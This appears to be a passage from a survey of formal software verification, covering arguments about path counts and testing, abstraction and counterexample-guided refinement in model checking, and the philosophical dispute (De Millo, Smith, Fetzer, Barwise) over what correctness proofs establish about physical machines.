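They also consider model checking as a solution, but argue that it helps only if the software corresponds to a well-behaved model, and that showing this takes about as long as testing all the paths. The 2019 paper is more favourable to model checking and lists some of its successes, including hardware with at least 10⁵⁰ states. Yet it concludes that all the approaches it surveys are tractable only for small programs, nominally those with fewer than ten branches.

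### Why the number of paths is the wrong measure

Consider a program with a counter that starts at 0 and a hundred branches in a row. At each branch it reads a new input bit and adds either 0 or 1 to the counter. This program has 2¹⁰⁰ paths. But what it can do next depends only on where it is in the text and on the value of the counter. After i branches the counter has one of i + 1 values, so the number of pairs of program point and counter value is

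1 + 2 + 3 + … + 101 = 5,151.

A checker can prove that the counter never exceeds 100 by visiting each pair once. About 10²⁹ paths end in the pair where the program has finished and the counter is at 50. The checker examines that pair once, whereas someone testing paths one at a time would repeat the same work for each path.

This program keeps almost none of its input. Suppose instead that each branch sets its own bit, which the program keeps. Each path then leads to a different state, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible final states. A checker that stored them one by one would fail. But the set of final states contains every combination of the hundred bits, so the formula "true" describes it, and its decision diagram needs no tests. After i branches, the set contains every state in which the remaining bits are still 0, and its diagram needs 100 − i tests.

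Showing that these programs correspond to their models also doesn't take long. A tool can translate each branch into one clause of the transition relation, so the effort grows with the program's length, not its number of paths. Someone must first define exactly what each statement of the programming language does, and Sifakis, in his part of the lecture by Clarke and colleagues, warns that this may not be easy for languages such as C or Java. Once written, though, the definition holds for every program in the language. James Fetzer raised a different objection in 1988, questioning whether a proof can establish anything about a physical machine, and translation doesn't answer it.

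Large programs in actual use also count against the path argument. Imbert and Ardourel (2022), in *Formal Verification, Scientific Code, and the Epistemological Heterogeneity of Computational Science*, report that Airbus used a tool called Astrée to prove that the A340's primary flight control software has no runtime errors (failures during execution, such as division by zero). The program has 132,000 lines, which at one branch per ten lines would give 2¹³²⁰⁰ paths. Astrée uses abstract interpretation rather than model checking. This related method calculates with approximations, such as ranges of possible values, that cover all the paths at once. A program without runtime errors can still compute the wrong thing, but the proof rules out these errors on every path, which nobody could have done by testing paths one by one. Imbert and Ardourel think philosophers have too often treated verification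 as all or nothing, when in practice people verify some properties of a program and leave others open.

The number of paths can also make a program look simpler than it is. A routine that multiplies two 64-bit numbers without branching has one path but 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, so testing that path once shows very little. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 because its software tried to convert a 64-bit number to 16 bits, and the number was too large to fit. The same conversion works for smaller numbers. So a pacemaker could still fail even if someone had tested every path in its software once.

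### Whether error statistics apply to software

Symons and Horner acknowledge that scientists seldom test everything. To study a thermometer's errors, for example, a scientist takes perhaps a hundred readings and applies statistics. They argue that this method does not generally work for software, because statistical inference needs random variables, and random variables "admit of no conditionality" of the kind that programs contain.

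This argument seems to be mistaken. Suppose a tester draws inputs at random from those the program will meet in use, and records 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is right. The recorded value is a random variable, however many branches the program went through. If 4,603 such runs all give the right output, the tester can be 99% confident that the program fails on fewer than one input in a thousand. The number of runs needed is the same for a program with two paths as for one with 2¹⁰⁰.

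They also estimate that a statistician would need a sample of size 100 to the power D, where D is the number of paths. For 10⁸ paths, that number has two hundred million digits. The estimate treats every path as a separate dimension. But for measuring how often a program fails, the paths are more like members of a population, so the sample doesn't need to grow much with their number, just as an opinion poll doesn't need to be much larger for a country than for a town.

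Statistics can't establish very high reliability. To show with the same confidence that a pacemaker fails on fewer than one input in a billion, a tester would need more than four billion successful runs. The tester must also be able to recognise a wrong output, which is often difficult in science, where people run a program because they don't know the answer. The result holds only for the kind of use from which the tester took the inputs, so it may no longer apply if people start to use the program differently. The 2019 paper makes a similar point about running software for a long time and counting its failures. Such a record describes only the behaviour observed during that time, and much of the program may not have run at all.

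Symons and Horner cite a study by Les Hatton of about fifteen scientific programs, each at least 50,000 lines long, whose results were accurate to one significant digit at most. This is worrying, but Hatton did measure the error in these large programs, and Symons and Horner don't explain how he could have done so if such error were impossible to measure. In a later article, they themselves report that average software error rates from four decades of studies agree well with one another.

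### The formal argument

In 2019 Symons and Horner added a proof that no verification method can finish in finite time for all software. They wanted a proof that doesn't rely on the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide for every program and input whether the program will stop, because an engineer might dismiss that problem as a special case. They are arguing against the philosophical ideal of error-free software, and they acknowledge that probably nobody who works on verification hopes for a fully general method.

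The proof uses "model" in the logician's sense, for a structure in which certain sentences are true. It goes as follows:

1. A program S satisfies a specification H only if each model of H maps onto or into some model of S in a way that preserves its structure.
2. Nearly all scientific and business software has to do arithmetic, so H includes at least Robinson arithmetic, a short list of axioms about addition and multiplication.
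3. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, these axioms have infinitely many models that differ in structure.
4. Since programmers make mistakes, nobody can assume anything about S in advance. One therefore has to check each model of H in a separate action, which takes some minimum time.
5. Infinitely many such actions take infinite time.

The fourth step is the weak point. A finite proof can cover infinitely many cases. For example, the proof that the sum of two even numbers is even covers every pair without anyone checking each one. Similarly, by Gödel's completeness theorem, any first-order sentence that is true in all models (in the logician's sense) of a set of axioms has a finite proof from those axioms, and that proof covers all the models. Because programmers make mistakes, someone has to examine S, but no one has to examine it infinitely many times.

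The first two steps are doubtful as well. Specifications often leave a choice open. If H requires only a number greater than 5, a program that always returns 7 satisfies it, although H has many models to which nothing in the program corresponds. Model checking tests the opposite direction, whether H allows everything the program does. A real program with 32-bit numbers also doesn't satisfy Robinson's axioms. One of them is that adding 1 never gives 0, but in 32-bit arithmetic 4,294,967,295 + 1 is 0.

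A referee had objected that by "arithmetic" people mean the ordinary natural numbers, not the exotic structures that the theorem supplies. Symons and Horner reply that they know of no reason in principle why a specification must exclude those structures. They also offer a version of the proof meant to avoid them. Gödel's incompleteness theorem gives a sentence G that Robinson arithmetic can neither prove nor refute, so one can consistently add either G or its negation. Repeating this gives infinitely many different models, and they claim that every one consists of just the natural numbers with the usual operations. This is impossible, because G is either true or false in that structure, so one of the two additions is false there and the theory it produces has only exotic models.

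### Whether other sciences are better off

Angius (2014), in *Computational idealizations in software intensive science*, accepts much of the path-count argument but denies that it makes software different from what natural scientists study. Scientists can't test a law of nature in every case, just as programmers can't test every path through a program. This is the problem of induction. And if formal methods only show that a model of the program is correct, physicists have the same difficulty, since what they derive from a model is true of the world only if the model fits it.

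The comparison seems right, and it exposes something odd in how Symons and Horner count paths. They say Newton's theory of motion has only one path because it contains no conditional statements, but the theory applies to infinitely many arrangements of bodies, and nobody has tested it on all of them. Angius's *The problem of justification of empirical hypotheses in software testing* describes a specification as a falsifiable hypothesis about a program, and tests as attempts to refute it. Testers look for the cases most likely to go wrong, so the fraction of paths they cover is a poor guide to how much they have learned.

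Generalising from tests is still riskier for software than for beams. Physicists can often assume that nearby cases behave similarly, so if a beam holds 100 kg and 102 kg, they can infer that it will hold 101 kg. But a program may contain a line that applies only to 101. This is a reason to use methods that examine the program text, where such a line is visible.

Replying to Angius, Symons and Horner agree that some forms of model checking are effective, but add that this is a property of models of software, not of software itself. They also agree that static analysers, which examine a program without running it, are powerful and underused. But they say that such tools can't in general reveal how errors are distributed, because which branch a program takes may depend on values that can only be determined by running it. However, a static analyser can work without those values by examining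 both outcomes of every branch, which may produce false alarms but doesn't cause it to miss errors.

### Where the difficulty lies

The claim that there is no general method still holds, but for reasons that predate the path-count argument. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program with unlimited memory, whether it stops. A program with finite memory must eventually either stop or repeat a state, so an algorithm can decide in principle whether it stops. In practice this may take far too long, and the earlier comparison of P and PSPACE suggests that there is probably no method that is fast for every such program.

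Factoring is an example. Suppose a program reads 2,048 bits, branching once on each, and treats them as two 1,024-bit numbers greater than 1. It multiplies them and raises an alarm if the product equals a hard-coded number N. To determine whether the alarm can ever go off, a checker has to determine whether N is the product of two such numbers. Much of today's encryption depends on nobody being able to do this for a well-chosen N. A checker that could quickly answer every question of this kind would break that encryption.

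A counter program with 2,048 branches has just as many paths, but only 2,100,225 pairs of program point and counter value, all of which an ordinary computer can check in seconds. Most real programs lie between the two, and often the only way to find out how hard one is to check is to run the checker on it.

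## Checking a simplified model instead of the system

When a model is too large to check, an engineer can often check a smaller one that merges states differing only in details irrelevant to the requirement. Researchers call the smaller model abstract and the original concrete. The abstract model usually allows behaviors that the concrete one doesn't, so only some verdicts about it carry over to the concrete model.

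### Abstraction mappings

Let M be the concrete Kripke structure, and let α be a function that assigns an abstract state to each state of M. It merges two states if it assigns them the same abstract state. In their Turing lecture, Clarke and colleagues call α an abstraction mapping if it meets three conditions, which for a structure with several initial states are:

1. Initial states: if s is an initial state of M, then α(s) is an initial state of the abstract model.
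2. Transitions: if M has a transition from s to t, the abstract model has one from α(s) to α(t).
3. Labels: s and α(s) agree on every basic fact that the abstract model keeps.

The abstract model may drop basic facts that the requirement doesn't mention. The third condition prevents α from merging two states that differ on a fact the model keeps.

Together, the conditions ensure that the abstract model simulates M. A simulation relation pairs concrete states with abstract ones. Paired states must have the same labels, and if the concrete state can step to t, its abstract partner must be able to step to a partner of t. Every initial state of M must also be paired with an initial abstract state. Pairing each s with α(s) gives such a relation. The first condition ensures that initial states have initial partners, the third ensures that labels agree, and the second ensures that if s can step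 to t, α(s) can step to α(t).

The abstract model may have more transitions than the second condition requires. This is useful because finding exactly the required transitions would mean first building M, which may not fit into memory. Clarke, Grumberg and Long, in *Model Checking and Abstraction* (1994), avoid building M by executing the program text on abstract values, such as remainders after division by a fixed number instead of the numbers themselves. This yields all the required transitions and perhaps some superfluous ones. Their examples include a hardware multiplier and a pipelined arithmetic circuit, and some were too complex for decision diagrams alone.

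### Which verdicts carry over

A property is universal if it contains no E when written so that "not" applies only to basic facts. Both printer requirements are universal, and so is every LTL formula. Any universal property that holds on the abstract model also holds on the concrete model. Clarke and colleagues credit this result, the property preservation theorem, to Clarke, Grumberg and Long.

To see why, take any path s0, s1, s2, … of M. By the second condition, α(s0), α(s1), α(s2), … is a path of the abstract model, and by the third it has the same labels. If every abstract path eventually reaches p, then this one does, and so does the original path. For a formula with several A's, the same argument applies to each part in turn, starting with the innermost. At each stage, truth only needs to carry over from α(s) to s, because "not" applies only to basic facts.

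The argument fails for "there is a path" properties because an abstract path may have no concrete counterpart. Cousot and Cousot (2002), in *On Abstraction in Software Verification*, give the example of a program that repeats a loop as long as n ≠ 0 or b is true. Since b is always true, the program never stops. If the abstract model keeps n but drops b, it allows the program to leave the loop when n reaches 0, so "the program can stop" is true of the model but false of the program.

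For these properties, only a "no" carries over to M. If the abstract model has no path to a state with p, then M has none either, because any such path in M would have an abstract image. A formula such as AG EF start, which says that a restart is always possible, mixes A and E, and neither verdict carries over.

Grumberg, in *2-Valued and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement in Model Checking*, describes how to handle such mixed formulas. The abstract model has two sets of transitions. The first includes everything that at least one of the merged states can do, and the second includes only what all of them can do. The checker proves A-formulas with the first set and E-formulas with the second, and swaps the sets to refute them. It returns "true", "false" or "unknown", and the first two results carry over to M. However, standard model checkers don't work on these models.

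Another way to preserve more is to require a closer match between the models. A bisimulation is a single relation that is a simulation in both directions, so each of two paired states can match every step of the other. Bisimilar models satisfy the same CTL formulas, whether they use A, E or both. The converse is also true for finite models. Browne, Clarke and Grumberg (1988) showed how to construct, for any finite Kripke structure, a CTL formula that distinguishes it from every structure not equivalent to it, using a notion of equivalence similar to bisimulation. Clarke, Grumberg and Long note that merging preserves everything if it is compatible with all the operations in the program. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the factors, so if a program only multiplies and only tests last digits, the abstract model can drop the other digits without losing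 anything.

Two simulations, one in each direction, are weaker than a bisimulation. Suppose printer A has one waiting state, from which it may either print or jam. Printer B has the same states and a second waiting state, from which it can only print. B can match everything A does by ignoring its extra state. A can match everything B does by using its only waiting state for both of B's. But only B can reach a waiting state in which printing is certain to come next. The formula for this property uses E, so it isn't universal. Dams, Grumberg and Gerth point out in *Generation of Reduced Models for Checking Fragments of CTL* that two models that simulate each other agree on all universal CTL formulas. When only those formulas are needed, merging states that simulate each other gives smaller models than merging only bisimilar states.

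### A traffic light

A traffic light starts at green and cycles through green, yellow, red and back to green. It satisfies AG AF red, "infinitely often red", because it is never more than two steps from red. With only three states there are two natural ways to merge a pair:

| Merged states | Transitions of the abstract light | Property | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| green and yellow become "go" | go → go, go → red, red → go | AG AF red | fails |
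| yellow and red become "stop" | go → stop, stop → stop, stop → go | AG AF stop | holds |

*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2003) uses the first merging to show how false alarms arise. This merging meets all three conditions if the abstract model keeps only the fact "red", which is false in both green and yellow. The step from green to yellow becomes a transition from go to itself, so the abstract light can stay in go for ever, which the real light can't do. Researchers call such a failing run of the abstract model, one that matches no concrete run, a spurious counterexample.

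In the second merging, the abstract light must leave the "go" state immediately, so it always eventually reaches "stop". The same is true of the real light, where "stop" means "yellow or red", but this doesn't show that the real light eventually turns red.

Angius's *Software Verification and Scientific Methodology* (2011) nevertheless uses this merging to simplify checking AF red ("eventually red"). Its abstract light has only the labels "stop" and "go", so it doesn't determine whether AF red is true. If it kept the label "red", the third condition would rule out the merging, because red is true in one of the two merged states and false in the other. In the paper's printed transition relation, red returns to yellow, while the table above assumes the ordinary cycle, but the problem is the same in both.

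Suppose a faulty light has no red, and from yellow it can either stay yellow or return to green. Merging gives go → stop, stop → stop and stop → go, the same as for the working light. Because the two abstract models are identical, checking them cannot distinguish a light that always reaches red from one that never does. The merging is legitimate as long as the engineer reads the result as "eventually yellow or red". Angius's *Abstraction and Idealization in the Formal Verification of Software Systems* (2012) compares such simplifications with those scientists make when they study empirical systems.

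### Refining the model after a false alarm

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR, starts with a coarse abstract model and adds detail only where a false alarm shows that it is missing. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues describe it as a loop:

1. Check the abstract model. If the property holds, it holds of the concrete model too, and the program stops.
2. If the check fails, replay the counterexample on the concrete model. If a concrete run follows it all the way, the error is real, and the program stops.
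3. Otherwise, split the merged state where the replay got stuck, and return to step 1.

For the first merging of the traffic light's states, the check returns a run that stays in go forever. As the program replays this run, it tracks the set of concrete states the light could be in. The set starts as {green}, the only initial state in go. After one step it is {yellow}. The only successor of yellow is red, which isn't in go, so after the second step the set is empty and the counterexample is spurious.

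Replaying an endless run requires a stopping point. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues prove that it's enough to go round the abstract loop m + 1 times, where m is the number of concrete states in the loop's smallest merged state. A concrete run that gets this far has visited one of those m states twice, so it can repeat for ever. Here m is 2, and the replay fails on its third visit to the state "go".

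The replay got stuck in yellow, which is called a dead-end state because it has no transition to a go state. The abstract transition from go to go comes from green, which is called a bad state. A refinement must separate the dead-end states from the bad ones. Here, splitting go into green and yellow separates them and restores the original light. The second check finds that AG AF red is true for this light.

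A larger merged state may also contain states that are neither dead-end nor bad, and the program can put these on either side of the split. Finding the split that adds the fewest abstract states is NP-hard, so the program uses a faster method that doesn't always find it. (Some verifiers for trained networks split cases in a similar way.) Each split creates more abstract states, so on a finite model refinement must end, at worst when it reaches the concrete model. This guarantee covers universal properties whose counterexamples are single paths, with or without a loop.

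Refinement can come close to this worst case. Suppose the light stays in each colour for 60 seconds and counts them down, which gives 180 states. Ignoring the timer leaves three abstract states, each with a transition to itself and one to the next colour. This model is enough to prove that green never changes directly to red, AG(green → AX ¬red), but not AG AF red, because the abstract light can stay green for ever. The real light passes through 120 green and yellow states in a row before it reaches red. If an abstract model merges any two of them, it contains a loop that avoids red, and the check fails. Refinement therefore can't succeed until it has separated all 120, and by then the abstract model has at least 121 states, compared with the original 180. A certificate works better here, because the number of seconds until red falls at every step.

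Refinement can make checking real hardware much faster. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues compared their program with a checker that only removes variables that can't affect the requirement. Their program was about forty times as fast on the largest of three industrial designs, but it saved only a seventh of the time on another benchmark. They also tried it on a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 latches, which two versions of existing checkers had failed to handle. Their program needed three refinements and found a subtle error.

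### Predicate abstraction

A program's variables can take too many values for anyone to choose the groups one by one. Predicate abstraction groups program states by a few yes-or-no conditions on the variables, called predicates, such as x = 0 or x < y. An abstract state consists of a point in the program text and the truth value of each predicate. With k predicates, there are at most 2ᵏ abstract states for each program point, even if the variables have infinitely many possible values.

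Grumberg suggests taking the first predicates from the requirement and from the conditions in "if" and "while" statements. For each statement in the program, a solver then works out which combinations of the predicates' truth values can follow each earlier combination. If the abstract program produces a spurious counterexample, the checker looks for new predicates that exclude it. Clarke and colleagues list Microsoft's SLAM project, which checks device drivers, among the software checkers that use this kind of refinement.

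The hard part is finding good predicates. Cousot and Cousot give a program in which x starts at 100 and y at −200. While x ≠ 0, the program subtracts 1 from x and adds 2 to y. At the end, y must equal 0. If the only predicates are x = 0 and y = 0, the abstract program can leave the loop with y ≠ 0, so the checker raises a false alarm. It might then add the predicates x = 99 and y = −198, then x = 98 and y = −196, and so on through a hundred passes.

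The single predicate 2x + y = 0 would be enough instead. (The paper prints it with a minus sign, which doesn't fit the starting values.) It is true at the start, and each pass through the loop keeps it true, because 2(x − 1) + (y + 2) = 2x + y. When the loop ends, x = 0, so y = 0. Cousot and Cousot point out that a static analysis that looks for linear equations finds this one automatically, whereas refinement from counterexamples may not.

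### When the abstraction stays implicit

The preservation theorem applies only if the abstract model is an abstraction of the program. Cousot and Cousot observe that most formal methods work on an approximate model of what a program does, and that the abstraction behind it is "usually left implicit and not discussed". They write that in model checking, people often make the abstraction by hand without discussing whether it's correct. The three conditions relate the abstract model to a concrete one, so if nobody has checked them, a "yes" is a result about the abstract model only.

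For universal properties, an extra transition in the model can at worst cause a false alarm, but a missing one can hide an error. Suppose a real traffic light has a night mode in which it flashes yellow, and a fault can keep it in that mode forever. An engineer who forgets the night mode and models the light as a three-state cycle will find that AG AF red holds in the model. But the theorem doesn't apply, because the real light can stay yellow and the model can't, which violates the second condition.

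Proving that the conditions hold may take as much work as a proof by hand. Cousot and Cousot note that for safety properties, finding an adequate abstract model is logically equivalent to finding an inductive invariant. An abstract model that passes the check gives such an invariant, namely the set of concrete states whose abstract counterparts are reachable in the abstract model. This set contains the initial states, no transition leads out of it, and it contains no bad state because the check succeeded. The human effort that used to go into the proof now goes into designing the model, and Cousot and Cousot conclude that this saves much only if nobody proves the model correct.

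The objection is strong against models that people write by hand, but weaker against models that a tool derives from the program text, as in predicate abstraction or the method of Clarke, Grumberg and Long, because someone has to show only once that the tool meets the three conditions. In his part of the Turing lecture, Sifakis recommends generating models automatically, partly to avoid errors in building them. A team that checks a protocol's design before writing any code has no program text to start from, so it has to write the model by hand, and someone still has to compare the model with the code once the code exists.

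## Whether a proof can say anything about a physical machine

Even when a tool derives the model from the program text, the model describes only that text, while users depend on the machine that runs it. The machine can overheat, a stray particle can flip a bit in its memory, or it can receive signals its designers didn't anticipate. From the late 1970s to the 1990s, computer scientists and philosophers argued about what a proof of correctness can establish about such a machine. Most of them had Floyd-Hoare style proofs in mind, but their arguments also apply to model checking, because a "yes" from a correct model checker amounts to a theorem about a Kripke structure.

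### Programs as mathematical objects

In 1969 Hoare called programming an exact science, arguing that one can in principle deduce from a program's text all its properties and everything that will happen when it runs in a given environment. *Can Programs Be Verified?* (Rapaport, 2012) quotes this claim and a passage in which Hoare names a limit. Hoare wrote that if the correctness of a program, its compiler (which translates it into machine instructions) and the computer's hardware have all been established with mathematical certainty, people can predict the program's results with "a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

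Emerson applies the same view to model checking when he remarks that a program is a mathematical object with well-defined behaviour. The view is still current. *Meanings as programs* (2025), for example, presents a mathematical theory whose objects are programs, data structures and instructions, and whose theorems describe their properties.

The view is attractive because nobody needs an experiment to find out that x is 1 after a program sets it to 0 and adds 1. Similarly, the printer's transition table is enough to determine whether both processes can print at once. If the table rules this out but a real computer lets it happen, someone who holds this view can reply that the deduction was right and the computer didn't follow the table.

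### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis made an early attack on program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). Their main objection was that proofs about programs never go through the process that makes people believe mathematical proofs.

A mathematician who finds a proof tells colleagues about it and, if they are convinced, writes it up for referees. Readers then restate the proof in their own terms, generalize it and use the theorem elsewhere. This process corrects errors, though sometimes slowly. In 1879 Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map, and Heawood found the flaw only eleven years later. An American and a Japanese group once announced contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, but the calculations were complicated and neither group could find a mistake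 in the other's. The Japanese group went back to reconsider only after a third group had obtained the American result in another way. De Millo and colleagues conclude that a proof by itself does little to raise confidence in a theorem.

They argue that proofs about programs can't go through this process. Even for a small program, such a proof may fill dozens of pages with shallow steps that nobody wants to read. It may also be useless for a program that differs by a single line. People can therefore only believe it blindly or not at all.

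De Millo and colleagues thought a fully automatic verifier was out of the question, but they imagined a programmer feeding 300 lines into one and returning hours later to a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer would then know that the program agrees with its specification, but not how dependable it is or what happens when it exceeds its limits. Designers who trust the message may also leave out safeguards. Euclid, a language designed for verified programs, had no special provisions for handling run-time errors because, according to the notes on the language, verified programs should not have such errors. De Millo and colleagues also predicted that a real program would never get the message, since every large program has faults.

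The proof about Airbus's flight control software shows that this prediction was wrong, at least for particular properties. A "no" from a model checker is also more useful than they expected, since it usually comes with a counterexample. The paper's tone still drew criticism forty years later. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, reports that Harry Lewis included the paper in a collection of 46 classic papers in computer science, and that a colleague of Lewis's complained of "polemical overreach".

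John McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, replied that researchers had always expected these proofs to be too long and dull for people to check, and had planned for computers to check them. The logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, added that programmers can make the proofs easier by dividing programs into modules and writing them with verification in mind. In his experience, the proofs rarely need much ingenuity.

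De Millo and colleagues also raised an objection that doesn't depend on who reads the proof. They argued that because people's wishes for a program are informal and the program is formal, getting from one to the other must involve an informal step, which no formal proof can cover. Neither McCarthy nor Barwise disputes this in his reply. McCarthy's list of ways a verified program can fail includes a specification that doesn't describe what the customer wanted, and Barwise notes that errors often enter when someone translates an English description into formal notation.

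### A model without the moon

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time. The station had detected its own radar signals reflecting off the risen moon, a possibility its designers had not foreseen.

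In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith argues that a proof of correctness would probably not have revealed this problem. Before people build such a system, they form a model by deciding which things in the world it has to deal with and ignoring the rest. They then write both the program and the specification in terms of that model. A proof shows that the program and the specification agree, so Smith prefers to call this "relative consistency" instead of correctness. If the model leaves out the moon, the program and the specification will too, and the proof can still succeed. For example, the formula AG(alarm → missiles) can be true in a Kripke structure in which only missiles cause strong echoes.

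A specification can also be wrong when the model is fine. Smith gives the example of a program meant to factor a number C, with the specification "produce A and B such that A × B = C". A program that always answers 1 and C satisfies this. For 14 it gives 1 and 14, although its author wanted 2 and 7. If the author adds that neither number may be 1, the program can still answer −1 and −14.

Smith's central claim is that nobody has a theory of how models relate to the world. Model theory, the branch of logic that program verification draws on, studies how formulas relate to mathematical structures, but not how those structures relate to anything physical. Testing a missile defence system against simulated attacks doesn't solve this problem, because a simulation contains only what the model contains. Confidence has to come from using a system in its real setting, where it must have room to fail,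 and nobody wants to gain that experience with missile defence.

He does grant that proofs are useful. To construct one, people have to state their model explicitly, and this often reveals simple errors. He calls a proof "added insurance" on top of experience.

Peter Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, replies that a description can leave things out and still be accurate. The statement that a jacket is red can be true even though it doesn't mention the jacket's size. A scale model of an aircraft, by contrast, has its own length and weight, which differ from those of the real aircraft. Ladkin also adapts an argument that Bishop Berkeley made against John Locke's theory of perception. Designers who knew the world only through their models could never judge whether a model fits. If they can judge this, they must have some direct access to the world and can sometimes describe it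 in the specification without a model in between. The question hardly arises for a program that only does mathematics, where Smith himself says the relation between model and world is fairly unproblematic.

Ladkin is right that an incomplete description can be true. But a requirement such as AG(alarm → missiles), that the alarm is on only when there are missiles, covers everything that can set off the alarm, so a cause that nobody listed can violate it. Checking the listed causes more carefully won't reveal a missing one. Ladkin accepts that it may be impossible to determine precisely whether a system such as missile warning does what its users intend.

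### Fetzer's argument

The philosopher James Fetzer started the fiercest round of the dispute with a September 1988 article in Communications of the ACM. According to Barwise, Fetzer thought De Millo and his co-authors had reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. Fetzer's own argument would apply even if experts had read every line of a proof and the specification were exactly right.

William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young, who disagreed with Fetzer, summarized his argument in three steps. Fetzer called the summary perfectly reasonable, as long as the first step expressed what supporters of verification believe. With the premises between the steps written out, it runs as follows:

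1. Program verification is supposed to guarantee, by mathematical means, how a program will perform.
2. A mathematical proof can give certainty only about abstract objects.
3. An algorithm is an abstract object, which a machine cannot execute, so a proof can establish its properties conclusively.
4. A program that a machine can execute is part of a physical system, and helps to cause what that system does.
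5. People can only know from experience what a physical system will do, and such knowledge is always uncertain.
6. So no mathematical proof can guarantee how a program will perform when a machine executes it.
7. People therefore have little to gain and much to lose from trying to provide such guarantees.

Fetzer thinks that supporters of verification overlook this because they use "program" in two senses. It can mean a logical structure, which people can reason about mathematically, and this makes verification seem possible. It can also mean a cause of physical events in a computer, which is what people want to verify.

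In the printer example, a proof about the eight-state graph shows conclusively that the two processes never print at the same time. In a real computer, whether process 1 may print depends on something like the electric charge in a memory cell. The proof doesn't rule out that a stray particle changes that charge and both processes print at once. Fetzer calls the proof about the graph an absolute verification. For the computer, he allows only relative verification, which depends on assumptions that experience may refute.

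Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, gives a very short counterexample to the claim that program verification is never possible. If the specification is a logical truth, such as "the printer is on or it is not on", a one-step proof shows that any real program on any real machine satisfies it. This refutes the claim, but a specification that every machine satisfies gives no information about what a particular machine will do. The counterexample doesn't affect Fetzer's argument for specifications that a malfunctioning machine could violate, which are the ones people want to check.

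### Whether anyone had promised certainty

In a 1989 letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven other computer scientists attacked the assumption that verification is supposed to give a guarantee. They wrote that Fetzer had cited no published claim that it does, and that technical papers on verification carefully explain its limits. They also accused him of ignoring work on the verification of compilers, operating systems and hardware, and added that his argument, if sound, would count equally against most of theoretical computer science. They called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that the editors should not have published it. Peter Denning, the editor in chief, answered that four well-known computer scientists had reviewed the article and that it had gone through four rounds of revision.

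In his reply to Ardis and colleagues, Fetzer said that Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had expressed the idea of absolute verification, even if nobody had used the phrase. Hoare's 1969 claim partly supports Fetzer, since it covers all the consequences of executing a program. When Barwise copied the claim from Fetzer's article, the words "in any given environment" were missing. The mathematician Richard Dudley pointed this out in a letter, which Barwise printed in 1990 with a reply. Barwise admitted the mistake but thought that the missing words don't settle the matter, because "environment" can mean either a computer's physical surroundings or a mathematical object that represents them. If Hoare meant the physical surroundings, Fetzer's argument applies. If he meant the mathematical object, the claim can be true, but its usefulness depends on how well that object matches the real surroundings.

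Dudley quotes a 1986 article in which Hoare calls computers "mathematical machines" and programs "mathematical expressions". Hoare then says that these are general principles and concedes that all the actual evidence is against them: "Nothing is as I have described it". Dudley thinks Hoare was writing about how programmers should work in the future.

Fetzer also made concessions. He told Ardis and colleagues that he did not object to forms of verification that give up the search for certainty. He denied having called verification useless, and said only that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee how a program will perform. He also admitted that his sentence about assembly language, a notation close to machine instructions, might be literally false. His critics acknowledged that the goal of trustworthy systems had not yet been reached. After these concessions, the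 two sides disagreed less about what a proof can establish than about whether anyone had claimed it could establish more.

### How small the gap is

Bevier and his co-authors accepted that verification is about physical computers, but thought the difference between a machine and its description was small enough to make Fetzer's objections unimportant. As Barwise reports, they proposed to describe a computer in detail, down to its logic gates. An AND gate, for example, should output 1 only if both its inputs are 1, though a physical gate doesn't always do this. They regarded verification as a physical science that aims to predict very accurately what programs will do when they run.

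The more gates a chip has, the smaller the difference has to be. Suppose a chip has a billion gates, and each operates a billion times a second and goes wrong once in 10¹⁸ operations. Then the chip makes one error per second on average. Real chips have to do much better, and engineers can only know that they do by measuring. Predictions about computers may be extremely accurate, as Bevier and his co-authors say, but people learn this from experience, as Fetzer said.

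The editor of the magazine asked John Dobson and Brian Randell to put the dispute into perspective. They thought that supporters of verification had oversold it, but also that Fetzer had confused explanatory reasons (why something is the case) with evidential reasons (why we should believe it). A proof of correctness gives people a reason to expect that a physical machine will work, because it excludes certain kinds of error, but it doesn't explain why the machine works. For the printer, it excludes errors caused by the order in which the processes take their steps, but not errors caused by a faulty memory cell. Dobson and Randell held that people can refute the hypothesis that a program will execute correctly but can never prove it.

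### The Fallacy of Identification

Barwise thought these defenders gave up too quickly on the claim that verification is mathematics. He classed verification as applied mathematics, like the mathematics people use to learn about bridges and planets.

He describes two ways to apply mathematics. One is to assume axioms about a part of the world and deduce consequences, which are true if the axioms are. The other is to build a mathematical model and prove theorems about it, which correspond to facts if the model fits. In both cases the result is a conditional, and there is usually no mathematical proof that the "if" part is true. People can still have good reasons to believe it, such as the model's record of correct predictions. In an example from Dudley's letter, an astronomer can predict very accurately where a satellite will be without claiming to have proved that it will be there.

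Barwise uses the term "Fallacy of Identification" for the mistake of treating a mathematical model as the thing it represents. Mathematicians naturally do this while working on a proof, because their intuitions about the real thing help them find theorems. Once the proof is finished, they have to remember that it is about the model. He thinks people who work on verification sometimes forget this, since they often leave it unclear whether their theorems are about a model of a computer or about a computer.

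Barwise accuses Fetzer of the same fallacy about proofs. Fetzer says that a real proof is a sequence of formulas, each of which is either given or follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Barwise replies that this is only the logicians' model of a proof, and that people had been proving theorems for thousands of years before logicians built it. Mathematicians often prove one case and observe that the others follow by symmetry. Barwise had not found this step as a general rule in any formal system. In the nine-state printer model, for instance, the proof that process 1 eventually prints also works for process 2 with the numbers swapped.

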